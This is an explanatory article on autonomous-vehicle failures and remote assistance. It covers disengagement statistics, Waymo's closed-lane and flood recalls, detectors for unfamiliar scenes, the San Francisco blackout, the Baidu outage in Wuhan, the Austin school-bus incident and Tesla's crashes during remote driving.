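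Khan and colleagues placed about 1% of reports in a category for causes outside the automated driving system, including construction zones, obstacles and unexpected road conditions. This figure does not measure how often unfamiliar situations cause disengagements. For example, if a car fails to predict what a person directing traffic will do, the company may report a prediction error without mentioning that the person was directing traffic.

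Companies can give more detail when a regulator asks. After the 2017 reports, the DMV asked eight companies for clarification. According to The Drive's *California Reports Highlight Autonomous Cars’ Shortcomings*, Waymo then disclosed that a car had missed a sign banning right turns on red, and Cruise listed trouble with construction cones.

### How easier roads lower the rate

A company can reduce its disengagement rate by testing on easier roads, even if its cars don't improve. Suppose a car disengages 0.2 times per 1,000 miles on quiet suburban roads and 2 times in a busy city centre. The company drives 100,000 miles each year but changes how many of them are on each kind of road. In the third year, it also improves the software enough to halve the rate on both.

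| Year | Suburban miles | City-centre miles | Disengagements | Rate per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: original software | 50,000 | 50,000 | 110 | 1.10 |
| 2: same software | 90,000 | 10,000 | 38 | 0.38 |
| 3: better software | 20,000 | 80,000 | 82 | 0.82 |

The disengagement rate falls by almost two-thirds in the second year, although the car is no better. It then more than doubles in the third year, even though the car disengages half as often on any given road. This can happen when a company finishes work in one area and starts in another, without any intent to deceive.

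The mix of roads in the real reports also changes a lot from year to year. Ordinary streets accounted for about 60% of disengagements with a stated location in 2022, but only 24% in 2023. Readers would need the number of miles driven on each type of road to tell whether the driving improved or the routes got easier.

Safety drivers also affect the disengagement rate. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that they may take over less often as they come to trust a car, even if the system has not changed. Lee, Nguyen Long and Choi (2025), in *Automated vehicles’ safety*, found that human perceptions, company characteristics and technical failures all influence disengagements.

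### Trends and rare cases

The reports are most useful for tracking one company over several years, provided that its roads, its definition of a disengagement and the purpose of its tests stay similar. Waymo's rate fell from 0.18 disengagements per 1,000 miles in 2017 to 0.076 in 2019 and 0.052 in 2025. This probably reflects real progress, but the size of the improvement is hard to interpret. Once Waymo's cars could carry paying passengers without a driver, the reports no longer included their routine miles, and the remaining tests may well have involved newer software or less familiar places.

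Even a perfectly consistent series of reports would contain too few rare situations to draw conclusions from. An event that happens once in a million miles would come up about three times in Waymo's 2025 test miles, about once in Zoox's, and probably not at all in Nuro's. The reports also leave out every rare situation that a car handled well, whether alone or with a remote assistant's advice. If a company reports five disengagements at oddly marked construction sites, its cars may have passed through five such sites or 500.

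## What happens when the car does not recognise that it needs help?

A silent failure is a wrong action that a car takes without registering any uncertainty. Remote assistants wait for requests, so they cannot correct a car that misreads a row of cones with high confidence.

A car that does not recognise that it needs help will not ask for it, so counts of help requests miss these failures, and driverless service has no safety driver to catch them. They become known through passenger complaints, police intervention, collisions or the company's own logs. One of the better documented examples, because of Waymo's recall filings, is from 2026, when its cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes.

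### Thirteen cars in closed work zones

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. On 11 April 2026 one of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo reported these events to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The company restricted freeway driving until it had made changes meant to help the cars recognise closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a lane closure and into lanes with active construction.

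That makes 13 entries. Waymo also mentioned "other events" without describing them, so 13 is a minimum.

Waymo said the software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". In the second case, the software may well have detected the cones but treated something else, such as a merging vehicle, as the greater danger, a problem that better cone detection would not fix. Elliot Slade, a passenger on one of the May trips, told CBS News (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*) that lanes were merging and other cars were "all over the place". Slade said the car sped up despite construction signs, lights and police ahead.

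In June Waymo recalled all 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a person at the wheel. The recall was a software update, so the cars didn't have to go back to a garage. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also gave its remote assistants more ways to help a car that had already entered a construction zone.

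Sources disagree about when the cars returned to freeways. According to Waymo's filing, freeway operations began to resume on 25 June. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* puts the return in July, and Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) gives 29 July, starting in Phoenix. The later dates may refer to rides for the public.

### Closed lanes again in the autumn

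Eight more closed-lane incidents followed between 1 October and 6 November, according to Waymo's next recall filing, as described in Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On 6 November Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", in the filing's words, quoted in Wilkins (2026), *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. Three days later, three cars entered freeway lanes closed off with cones. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of the 11 incidents.

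Also on 6 November, a Waymo car tried to pass a police traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that patrol cars running a traffic break weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold traffic back, usually so that somebody can clear the road ahead. In *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, Potter describes a video in which the car edges towards an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitates, until an officer swerves into the gap. The car then stayed behind with the other traffic. The California Highway Patrol said it had not been in contact with Waymo about the incident.

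California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, but the order became public only on 17 November. The DMV cited the traffic break and the three cars that had entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame. It noted that both incidents happened after Waymo had made corrections for the events in May (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips in its other markets too, but said it would keep testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

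The Burlingame date is a little uncertain. KPBS's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) gives 5 November, which would put those three cars among the first eight incidents and make the three on 9 November a separate group. But because both accounts involve three cars, there is some chance that they describe the same event.

Waymo filed the new recall, numbered 26E086, on 19 November. It covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet. At the end of November the company was still working on a permanent fix, and the interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. Waymo also filed another recall on 19 November over how its cars respond to officers directing traffic at intersections.

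Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, had already criticised Waymo's approach after the June recall in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*. He pointed out that the seven entries in May came after the company had restricted freeway driving and put mitigations in place. Events in the autumn strengthen his criticism, because cars entered closed lanes again after the June software and once more after the November update.

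The fixes may still have made entries rarer. Waymo gives over half a million rides a week, or roughly 2.9 million in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, so 11 incidents is a small number per ride. But most rides never come near a closed freeway lane, and, as with disengagements, the number of closures the cars handled well is missing. Eleven errors would be about one in 1,800 if the cars met 20,000 closures, and about one in 18 if they met 200.

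### Did any of the cars ask for help?

Waymo did not say in the June filing whether any of the 13 cars had requested remote assistance, and press accounts of the autumn incidents and the traffic break don't settle it either. Entering a construction zone "at speed" suggests that the software had registered no problem, so most of these were probably silent failures.

A car could have requested help too late. Waymo's cars keep driving while they wait for an answer, and at 65 mph a car covers about 290 metres in ten seconds. It could also have requested help in time but received bad advice. The car's hesitation on Interstate 280 might reflect low confidence, although a car can hesitate without requesting help.

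If the car did not recognise that it needed help, it needs better detection, but if it requested help too late, it needs to ask sooner or slow down first. Waymo's request logs would presumably show which happened, and the DMV could ask for them before it lifts the ban.

Giving remote assistants more ways to help a car inside a construction zone is useful only if a person or the software notices that the car is there. That may be easier than noticing the closure in advance, because a car that missed one sign may soon pass barriers, parked machinery and workers, and find no other traffic around it. Waymo could also protect its other cars by marking the closure on their shared map once the first car notices it. If no car notices, the whole fleet is at risk, because cars running the same software are likely to misread the same cones in the same way.

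### A flooded road in San Antonio

Software can also detect a hazard and still not stop the car. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be impassable and "proceeded at reduced speed", according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reported that the flood swept the car away.

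In May Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because on faster roads they might slow for such water without stopping. The software had registered that the road might be impassable, so this was not quite a silent failure, but the car should have stopped.

As an interim remedy, Waymo kept its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. Later in May it also paused service in parts of Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets. Such restrictions depend on Waymo predicting where the water will be, so that the car doesn't have to judge the water.

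### How software can detect that a scene is unfamiliar

Engineers call a scene out-of-distribution if it is unlike the system's training data. A detector scores how unfamiliar or uncertain each scene seems. If the score passes a threshold, the car can slow down, stop or request help. Engineers can calculate the score in several ways, and each method misses different kinds of unfamiliar scenes.

The cheapest is the network's own confidence. Suppose a network recognises only pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles, and gives an object raw scores of 6, 1 and 0 for the three. The usual formula, called softmax, raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

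confidence in "pedestrian" = e⁶ / (e⁶ + e¹ + e⁰) ≈ 403 / 407 ≈ 99%

The formula compares the three categories only with one another. If the object is a mannequin that has fallen off a lorry, the network can still give "pedestrian" a confidence of 99%, because it has no category for "none of these". High confidence is therefore poor evidence that the scene is familiar, although low confidence is still a useful warning.

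Another approach is to train several networks separately and measure how much they disagree. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2017) popularised this in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. If three of five networks would keep to the lane and two would leave it, the car has a reason to ask for help. Ovadia, Fertig, Ren and colleagues (2019) compared several ways of estimating uncertainty in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* and found that groups of networks gave the most reliable estimates as the data became less like the training set, although every method got worse. Networks trained on the same data can also share a mistake. All five might agree on driving up a closed freeway ramp, for example, if that data contained hardly any closed ramps.

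A detector can also measure distance from the training data directly. The network turns each scene x into a list of numbers, f(x), and the detector finds the closest scene xᵢ in its training set:

d(x) = minᵢ ‖f(x) − f(xᵢ)‖

A large d means that the system has seen nothing similar. Measuring d can catch a scene that all the networks misread with high confidence, but this depends on what the list of numbers captures. Cones, tarmac and lane markings are all common in training data, so a closed lane may look very close to an open one if the numbers don't record which side of the cones the car is on. Harmless novelties, such as a car covered in artificial grass, may also get a large d.

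Detecting unfamiliar scenes by estimating their probability, instead of their distance from the training data, can fail badly. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa, Teh and colleagues (2019) trained models on photographs of animals and vehicles. The models assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to the animal and vehicle photographs.

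Conformal prediction sets the threshold for any of these scores with a statistical guarantee. An engineer collects scores from n ordinary scenes that the system was not trained on, sorts them from lowest to highest, and picks an acceptable false-alarm rate α. The threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 999 scenes and α = 1%, that is the 990th score. A new ordinary scene will then score above the threshold at most 1% of the time.

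This guarantee covers only false alarms, so a detector could meet it and still miss every closed lane. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances Using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao, Kuck and colleagues (2022) instead set the threshold using examples of unsafe situations, which limits the proportion of them that the detector misses. About 20 examples are enough to keep misses at or below 5%.

Both versions assume that new scenes come from the same mix of situations as the examples, and the long tail is a problem largely because new scenes don't. The guarantee is also an average over all situations, so a detector that misses 5% of unsafe scenes could miss every flooded road if floods make up less than 5% of unsafe scenes.

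Some scenes contain only ordinary objects in an odd combination. In *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, Elhafsi, Sinha, Agia and colleagues (2023), from Marco Pavone's group at Stanford University, call these semantic anomalies. Their examples include a truck carrying traffic lights that are switched off and a picture of a stop sign on a billboard. The car may brake for the billboard because its object detector correctly identifies a stop sign. Their monitor turns the camera image into a written list of objects and prompts a language model to identify anything on the list that could cause the car to behave wrongly. In a driving simulator, the monitor's choice of anomalous scenes largely agreed with human judgement.

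The monitor can use only what is on the list, and a list such as "traffic cones, road, truck" could describe an open lane or a closed one. Language models also take time to respond, which matters at freeway speed.

Sinha, Elhafsi, Agia and colleagues (2024) addressed the delay in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*. A fast stage converts the description of a scene into a list of numbers and compares it with stored descriptions of ordinary scenes. A slower language model runs only if the match is poor, and works out whether the vehicle needs to change its plan. Meanwhile, the planner chooses only movements that keep its fallback options open, such as pulling over. The fast stage detected anomalies better than much larger GPT models that were asked to reason about each scene. But like other distance measures, it can miss a dangerous scene that resembles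 ordinary ones, and then the slow stage never runs.

*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha, Agia and colleagues, 2025) addresses what a robot should do after an alarm. During normal operation, the system uses vision and language models to work out where the robot could go and what it should avoid, so that it can quickly plan a safe route when a monitor raises an alarm. The researchers tested it in simulation and on a small drone. The San Antonio car needed something like this, since its software detected the water but chose the wrong response. The system would not help a car whose monitor failed to raise an alarm.

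### Detection rates and false alarms

A detection rate means little without its false-alarm rate, because a detector that flags everything catches every failure. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2018) set their detectors to raise false alarms on 5% of familiar images. In one test, a detector using plain softmax confidence missed 34.7% of the unfamiliar images. Their own method, which rescales the network's scores and slightly alters each image before classifying it, missed 4.3%.

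Those were small pictures of single objects, and the researchers needed some unfamiliar images to tune the method. Road scenes are harder. Chan, Lis, Uhlemeyer and colleagues (2021) built a test, *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, from photographs containing things that driving datasets lack, such as unusual animals and vehicles. Detectors had to mark which pixels belonged to the strange object. When set to catch 95% of those pixels, a detector using softmax confidence wrongly flagged about 72% of the other pixels, compared with about 15% for a network trained to be unsure about objects borrowed from another dataset.

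Even these tests are probably easier than a closed freeway lane, because the test pictures contain a strange object, while the cones closing a lane are individually familiar.

An error rate that looks low per image can also produce many false alarms on the road. A car that analyses ten images a second at an average of 10 mph processes 3,600 images in a mile. If 5% of them set off a false alarm, that is 180 false alarms a mile. Engineers can reduce the number by making the car wait until several images in a row look wrong, but at 65 mph it travels 29 metres for every second it waits.

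### Where to set the threshold

Lowering the threshold catches more silent failures but also causes more needless requests. Waymo's fleet drove about four million miles a week in early 2026. Suppose a car would make a serious mistake without noticing in 100 of those miles, and a request would always prevent it. The per-mile detection and false-alarm rates below are invented but plausible. The last column assumes each request takes 30 seconds of an agent's time and agents are busy 30% of the time, as in the earlier staffing estimate.

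| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Failures caught | Failures missed | Needless requests per week | Extra agents on duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 0.1% | 50 | 50 | 4,000 | 1 |
| Medium | 80% | 1% | 80 | 20 | 40,000 | 7 |
| Low | 95% | 10% | 95 | 5 | 400,000 | 66 |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium catches 30 more failures, but adds 1,200 needless requests for each extra failure caught. Lowering it from medium to low catches only 15 more and adds 24,000 needless requests for each. At the low threshold, Waymo would need nearly twice the 70 agents it had on duty in February, and passengers would sit through about one needless request per ride.

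For a company of Waymo's size, the six or so extra agents needed to move from the high threshold to the medium one are a modest expense for avoiding 30 more serious mistakes a week. Even the roughly 60 more needed for the low threshold might be worth paying for. False alarms may be a bigger problem than the expense of staff. A car that slows down on a freeway because of a false alarm creates a hazard. At the low threshold, only about one request in 4,200 would involve a real failure, and agents who see that many false alarms could easily start approving whatever the car proposes.

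The threshold for asking for help can vary from place to place. If a mistake is 1,000 times as bad as a needless request, the car should ask whenever the probability of a mistake is above 0.1%. On a quiet street, where a mistake might be only 20 times as bad, it should ask above 5%. By this reasoning, a car should ask far more readily on a freeway than in a car park, at least while it has time to wait for an answer. The rule works only if the software's estimate of that probability is roughly right, and the estimate is least reliable in an unfamiliar scene.

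## How does remote help itself fail?

A car that recognises a problem and requests help in time can still block a road or break the law. On public roads, answers have come too late, remote agents have got them wrong, and cars have been stuck in ways that no advice could fix.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo told California's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. At a dark light, the cars sometimes wait for a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go.

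For about five hours this caused no notable problems. At around 5 pm, confirmation requests rose well above normal and agents took longer to answer. Some cars sat at dark junctions and worsened the congestion. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended rides and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back to the depot.

The fleet logged 1,593 stoppage events, which are stops of two minutes or more from which a car cannot continue without outside help. Over 96% of them ended with the car driving on by itself, and people retrieved the remaining cars by hand. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, counts at least 63 retrievals, consistent with 4% of 1,593, or about 64. SFCTA also writes in its summary that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that is the number of stops. The 829 cars averaged nearly two stops each.

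Waymo cautions that not all the stops happened at dark traffic lights. Some may have been due to heavy traffic, erratic drivers or routine waits behind a stopped vehicle, and some of the retrieved cars were parked out of the way. The count is therefore an upper limit on the number of long stops caused by slow answers.

The 96% figure shows that few cars needed fetching, but it is a poor measure of the harm they did while they waited, because it counts a car that drove on after 20 minutes the same as one that drove on after two. According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. Waiting for confirmation at a dark junction is normally cautious, but not when the car is blocking an ambulance.

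City staff who tried to report the stalled cars also had to wait. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported that emergency personnel once spent 53 minutes on hold before reaching a Waymo representative.

### Why the wait can grow so suddenly

A company can run thousands of cars with a few dozen agents because the cars normally need help at different times. A blackout makes hundreds of them ask at once. Once the agents are all busy, a simple formula gives the average wait:

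wait = cars ÷ answers per minute − driving time between requests

Suppose all 829 cars were active and 70 agents were answering their requests, each taking 30 seconds per answer. The agents would give 140 answers a minute, so each car would get one every 829 ÷ 140 ≈ 5.9 minutes. If each car drove for three minutes after an answer before requesting another, it would spend the other 2.9 minutes waiting. With 35 agents, each car would get an answer every 11.8 minutes and spend 8.8 minutes waiting.

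The wait includes the 30 seconds the agent spends on the question, so it can't be shorter than that. When the formula gives less than 30 seconds, there is hardly any queue.

| Cars active | Agents | Driving time between requests | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 490 | 70 | 3 minutes | About 30 seconds |
| 829 | 70 | 3 minutes | 2.9 minutes |
| 829 | 35 | 3 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| 829 | 118 | 3 minutes | About 30 seconds |
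| 829 | 70 | 6 minutes | About 30 seconds |

Under these assumptions, 70 agents can serve up to about 490 cars with almost no delay, and each additional car lengthens the wait for all of them. This could explain why Waymo's cars worked for hours and then quite quickly began to fail.

All the inputs are assumptions. The 829 cars were in the area at some point during 11 hours, probably not all at once. Seventy is the number of agents Waymo reported two months later for its whole fleet, so San Francisco would have had only some of them. The 30 seconds and the three minutes are guesses. The real evening was probably milder than the second row of the table. At 140 answers a minute, agents would have given about 7,700 answers between 5 pm and 5:55 pm, most of them to cars that had waited more than two minutes, but Waymo logged only 1,593 stops of that length all day.

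The last two rows show that Waymo could eliminate the queue by having 48 more agents on duty or by halving how often its cars request help. Its fixes mostly take the second approach. Besides the new setting for areas without power, the company has added an internal alert for sudden jumps in requests about dead traffic lights. These fixes are sensible for a blackout but would do less in an earthquake or a flood, when the cars would presumably need help with many different problems that no single setting could resolve. At a hearing in March, Waymo's representatives declined to tell San Francisco's supervisors when the company would increase its capacity to respond.

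### Stopped cars in Wuhan

Adding remote agents doesn't help a car that can't reach them. On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* reported that the outage affected at least 100 cars and that nobody was hurt, although local media said some passengers were trapped for nearly two hours.

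Police did not explain what the "system failure" was. A Chinese commentary, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), says the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers and stopped where they were, a response meant to minimise risk. It also says that other drivers rear-ended some of the cars, and that passengers could not get effective help through the emergency button or the phone on the rear screen. This account is not an official finding, but a lost connection would explain why so many cars stopped together.

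Several American companies, including Aurora (2026), told Senator Markey that their vehicles would reach a safe state by themselves if nobody answered a request for remote help. That claim is much easier to show for one truck leaving a freeway than for 100 cars all looking for somewhere to stop in the same streets.

*La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that China suspended robotaxi authorisations for several months and had resumed them by late July. A draft national standard completed in June would require the driving system to handle an unstable connection or a failure of remote assistance by itself.

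### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. Texas law requires traffic in both directions to stop on a road like this one, and the Waymo car was the first vehicle to do so. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"

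A remote agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past a school bus while its stop arms were still out, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Nobody was hit. The board has not yet determined the probable cause.

Five human drivers also passed the bus. Three passed after the Waymo car stopped but before it sent its question, a fourth before the agent replied, and a fifth followed the Waymo car through. So the car at first did better than most drivers around it by stopping, and remote help made its behaviour worse. Without an answer, it would presumably have stayed stopped for longer.

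The agent may have thought the vehicle was not a school bus, thought its signals were off, or selected the wrong reply. A one-word answer doesn't show which of these happened. If the agent had to mark the lights and the stop arms separately on the image, Waymo's software would have more to check the answer against, though each answer would take longer.

### Can a car reject bad advice?

Every company that answered Senator Edward J. Markey said its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk", and Nuro wrote that its system can override inputs that could create a risk. Markey's office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on these assurances.

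As with the misread cones, the car's check on a remote agent's advice is better at catching an obstacle in the path than the agent's misreading of the scene. Passing a stopped school bus is dangerous mainly because a child might step out from behind it, so the path can be clear when the car checks it.

Software that trusted its agents would even have had a fairly good reason to go. Suppose it put the chance that the signals were active at 70%, and agents answer such questions correctly 98% of the time (both numbers are invented). Bayes' rule multiplies the odds before the answer by the chance of a "No" when the signals are on, divided by the chance of a "No" when they are off:

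odds after "No" = (70 ÷ 30) × (2 ÷ 98) ≈ 0.048

The probability that the school bus is loading falls from 70% to about 4.5%. But if passing a loading school bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting a little longer, the car should keep waiting unless that probability is below about 0.1%.

A second agent who also answered "No" would bring the probability down to about 0.1% if the two agents made their mistakes independently, but two people looking at the same awkward camera angle may well make the same ones. Still, a second opinion seems worth a few seconds for the small set of questions where a wrong "go" is far worse than a wrong "wait", such as those about school buses and railway crossings.

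### Violations before and after the recall

Waymo's cars had been passing stopped school buses for months before the January incident, at first because of their software. In the Atlanta case that led NHTSA to open an investigation in October 2025, a car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its far side, close to students who were getting off.

Waymo traced the problem to a software release it had deployed widely in mid-September, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature for keeping out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, so a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to get out of its way. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to this behaviour. It corrected the software in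 all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall in December.

The filing describes the software making this mistake without advice from an agent, so correcting the software would not have prevented the agent's wrong answer in January. Both failures look the same from the bus, so it is hard to judge from the number of violations whether the recall worked.

The violations continued. Education Week (2026) reported that the Austin school district had documented 23 with bus cameras by the time the National Transportation Safety Board opened its investigation on 23 January, including some after the recall. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as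 saying that "a majority of incidents" happened after the remedy date.

In Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, Waymo replies that it has improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is moderately good evidence of improvement, because the cameras that caught the earlier violations would probably have caught new ones in Austin. But the period includes the summer holidays, and the number of stopped buses the cars met is not public. NHTSA could learn more by counting how many of the later violations followed an agent's answer. If most did, Waymo needs to change the agents' training or the questions its cars send, and another correction to the driving software would do little.

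### What agents can see, and how long they can concentrate

The lack of a US driving licence or a slow connection is unlikely to explain the agent's error in the Austin case, though Markey's staff asked about both. The agent was in Michigan, and the Waymo agents who need only a foreign licence work overseas. A slow connection could have shown the agent an outdated picture, but several vehicles had time to pass the bus while its signals were on, so a picture from a fraction of a second earlier would have shown the same thing.

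Network delay is a bigger problem for remote driving. Markey's office cites a simulator study by Neumeier and colleagues (2019) in which a delay of about 300 milliseconds already made people drive worse. The office adds that nobody has established what delay would make remote *assistance* dangerous. Companies reported average one-way delays ranging from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, with worst cases of 333 at Zoox and 500 at May Mobility.

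These differences hardly matter for a stationary car waiting for advice. The 2.9-minute wait in the blackout illustration is about 700 times as long as the 250-millisecond delay from Waymo's overseas centres. Delay matters more if the car is moving or the scene is changing. Markey warned in his letter to the companies that information might be out of date by the time an agent acts on it. The seconds an agent spends thinking add much more delay than the network does.

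"Situation awareness" is psychologists' term for a person's grasp of what is around them, what it means and what will happen next. A driver builds it up continuously, but a remote operator has to build it within seconds, from screens, after the difficulty has started. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* argues that remote operators therefore have different needs from a driver in the vehicle. Rewinding the video helps, but it also lengthens the wait.

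People are also bad at spotting things they rarely see. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looking for objects in cluttered images missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If almost none of the vehicles that agents are asked about are school buses with active signals, agents could come to expect "No" and miss the exception. Nobody has published evidence that this happened in Austin, but the effect would get stronger as the software improved at recognising ordinary school buses, or as a company lowered its threshold for asking.

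The companies handle fatigue differently. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, day or night, with breaks away from their desks, and the company limits personal devices and irrelevant conversation in the room. May Mobility's agents work shifts of seven hours and 45 minutes and take ten minutes off for every 75 they work. May Mobility's schedule looks easier, although a 12-hour shift with few requests might be less tiring than a shorter one with many.

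How often agents give wrong answers is unknown. Markey asked the companies to describe every crash, near miss or disengagement that remote assistance had contributed to. Motional replied that there had been no such crash or near miss. May Mobility treated its answer as confidential. Aurora replied that its specialists do not operate the vehicle, which doesn't answer the question.

### When the police have to move the car

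Remote advice works only if the driving system can carry it out. During a fire near Redwood City, California, highway patrol officers made drivers turn around, and a Waymo car got stuck trying to get past the stopped traffic. Waymo's remote staff could not free it. One of them called 911 and said "our car is not able to turn around", according to a recording quoted in The Verge Today's *In a pinch, Waymo relies on cops and firefighters*. An officer eventually drove the car out.

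TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis* identified at least six cases in which first responders had to take control of a Waymo car and move it out of traffic during an emergency. They moved two cars during the San Francisco blackout.

On 1 March 2026 a Waymo car stopped across the path of an ambulance responding to a mass shooting in Austin. A police officer got into the car after about 30 seconds and, while in contact with Waymo, took nearly a minute to switch off the driving system and drive the car into a parking garage. Waymo says the episode took under three minutes (Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026)). A spokesperson for the ambulance service said in Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026) that the car briefly obstructed one ambulance but did not significantly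 affect patient care.

Six known cases are very few for a company that gives hundreds of thousands of rides a week, although there may be others that no reporter has found. But they are more serious than the number suggests, because driverless cars are more likely to get stuck when first responders have the least time to move them. Fires and shootings lead to road closures, crowds and officers waving traffic through, which driverless cars find hard to handle.

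Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, told the city's supervisors in March that first responders were becoming "a default roadside assistance" for the cars. Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos* also gives Waymo's reply that first responders had asked for a way to move the cars, and that the company does not want this to become the default. Both accounts can be true, since an officer with an ambulance waiting will want to be able to move the car at once. But Waymo could reduce how often officers need to do this by keeping more of its own roadside staff nearby.

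Some cars can't move even with good advice and a clear road. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic near San Francisco's Presidio, and some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*.

### Tesla's crashes under remote driving

Tesla's staff can drive a stuck car remotely instead of sending someone to it, and five crashes have happened while they were doing so. The table draws on Tesla's reports to NHTSA, as described in Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) and, for the two August crashes, UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*.

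| Date and place | Situation | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | The driving system would not move forward | A metal fence, after mounting the kerb | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | The safety monitor in the car requested help with navigation | A construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | The car had stopped on a dead-end road | A hidden tree stump | 2 mph |
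| August 2026, Dallas | The car had stopped between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV | The SUV | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026, Austin | The car was in an alley between a utility pole and a dumpster | The dumpster | 1 mph |

No passengers were on board in at least four of the crashes, and the last three caused only property damage. Network delay can't explain the slowest crashes. At 0.4 mph, a car moves about five centimetres during a 300-millisecond delay, so the operators in Dallas and Houston probably couldn't see the area close to the car well enough. Delay may have contributed to the two faster crashes, since a car at 9 mph moves 1.2 metres in the same time.

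Electrek points out that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision. Successful rescues don't produce crash reports, so these cases don't show how often interventions fail, and Tesla does not disclose how often its staff drive the cars remotely. Five crashes in 50 attempts would be alarming, but five minor crashes in 5,000 might well be better than leaving the cars in the road.

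The crash data are also easy to misread. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a blog post critical of Tesla, found that the company reported its driving system as engaged in all five crashes. It also found that two of the reports mention the remote operator only in the written description. Anyone sorting the reports by the standard fields would blame the software for crashes that happened while a person was driving.

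Motorhead also found that none of the more than 2,700 crash reports Waymo and Zoox have filed since 2021 describes a remote driver. Neither company lets its staff drive remotely, so this doesn't show that their way of dealing with stuck cars is safer. The risk with their cars comes from how long they block the road. San Francisco's supervisors asked Waymo how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic during the blackout, but the company declined to say.

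## Do the failures show missing common sense or limited generalisation?

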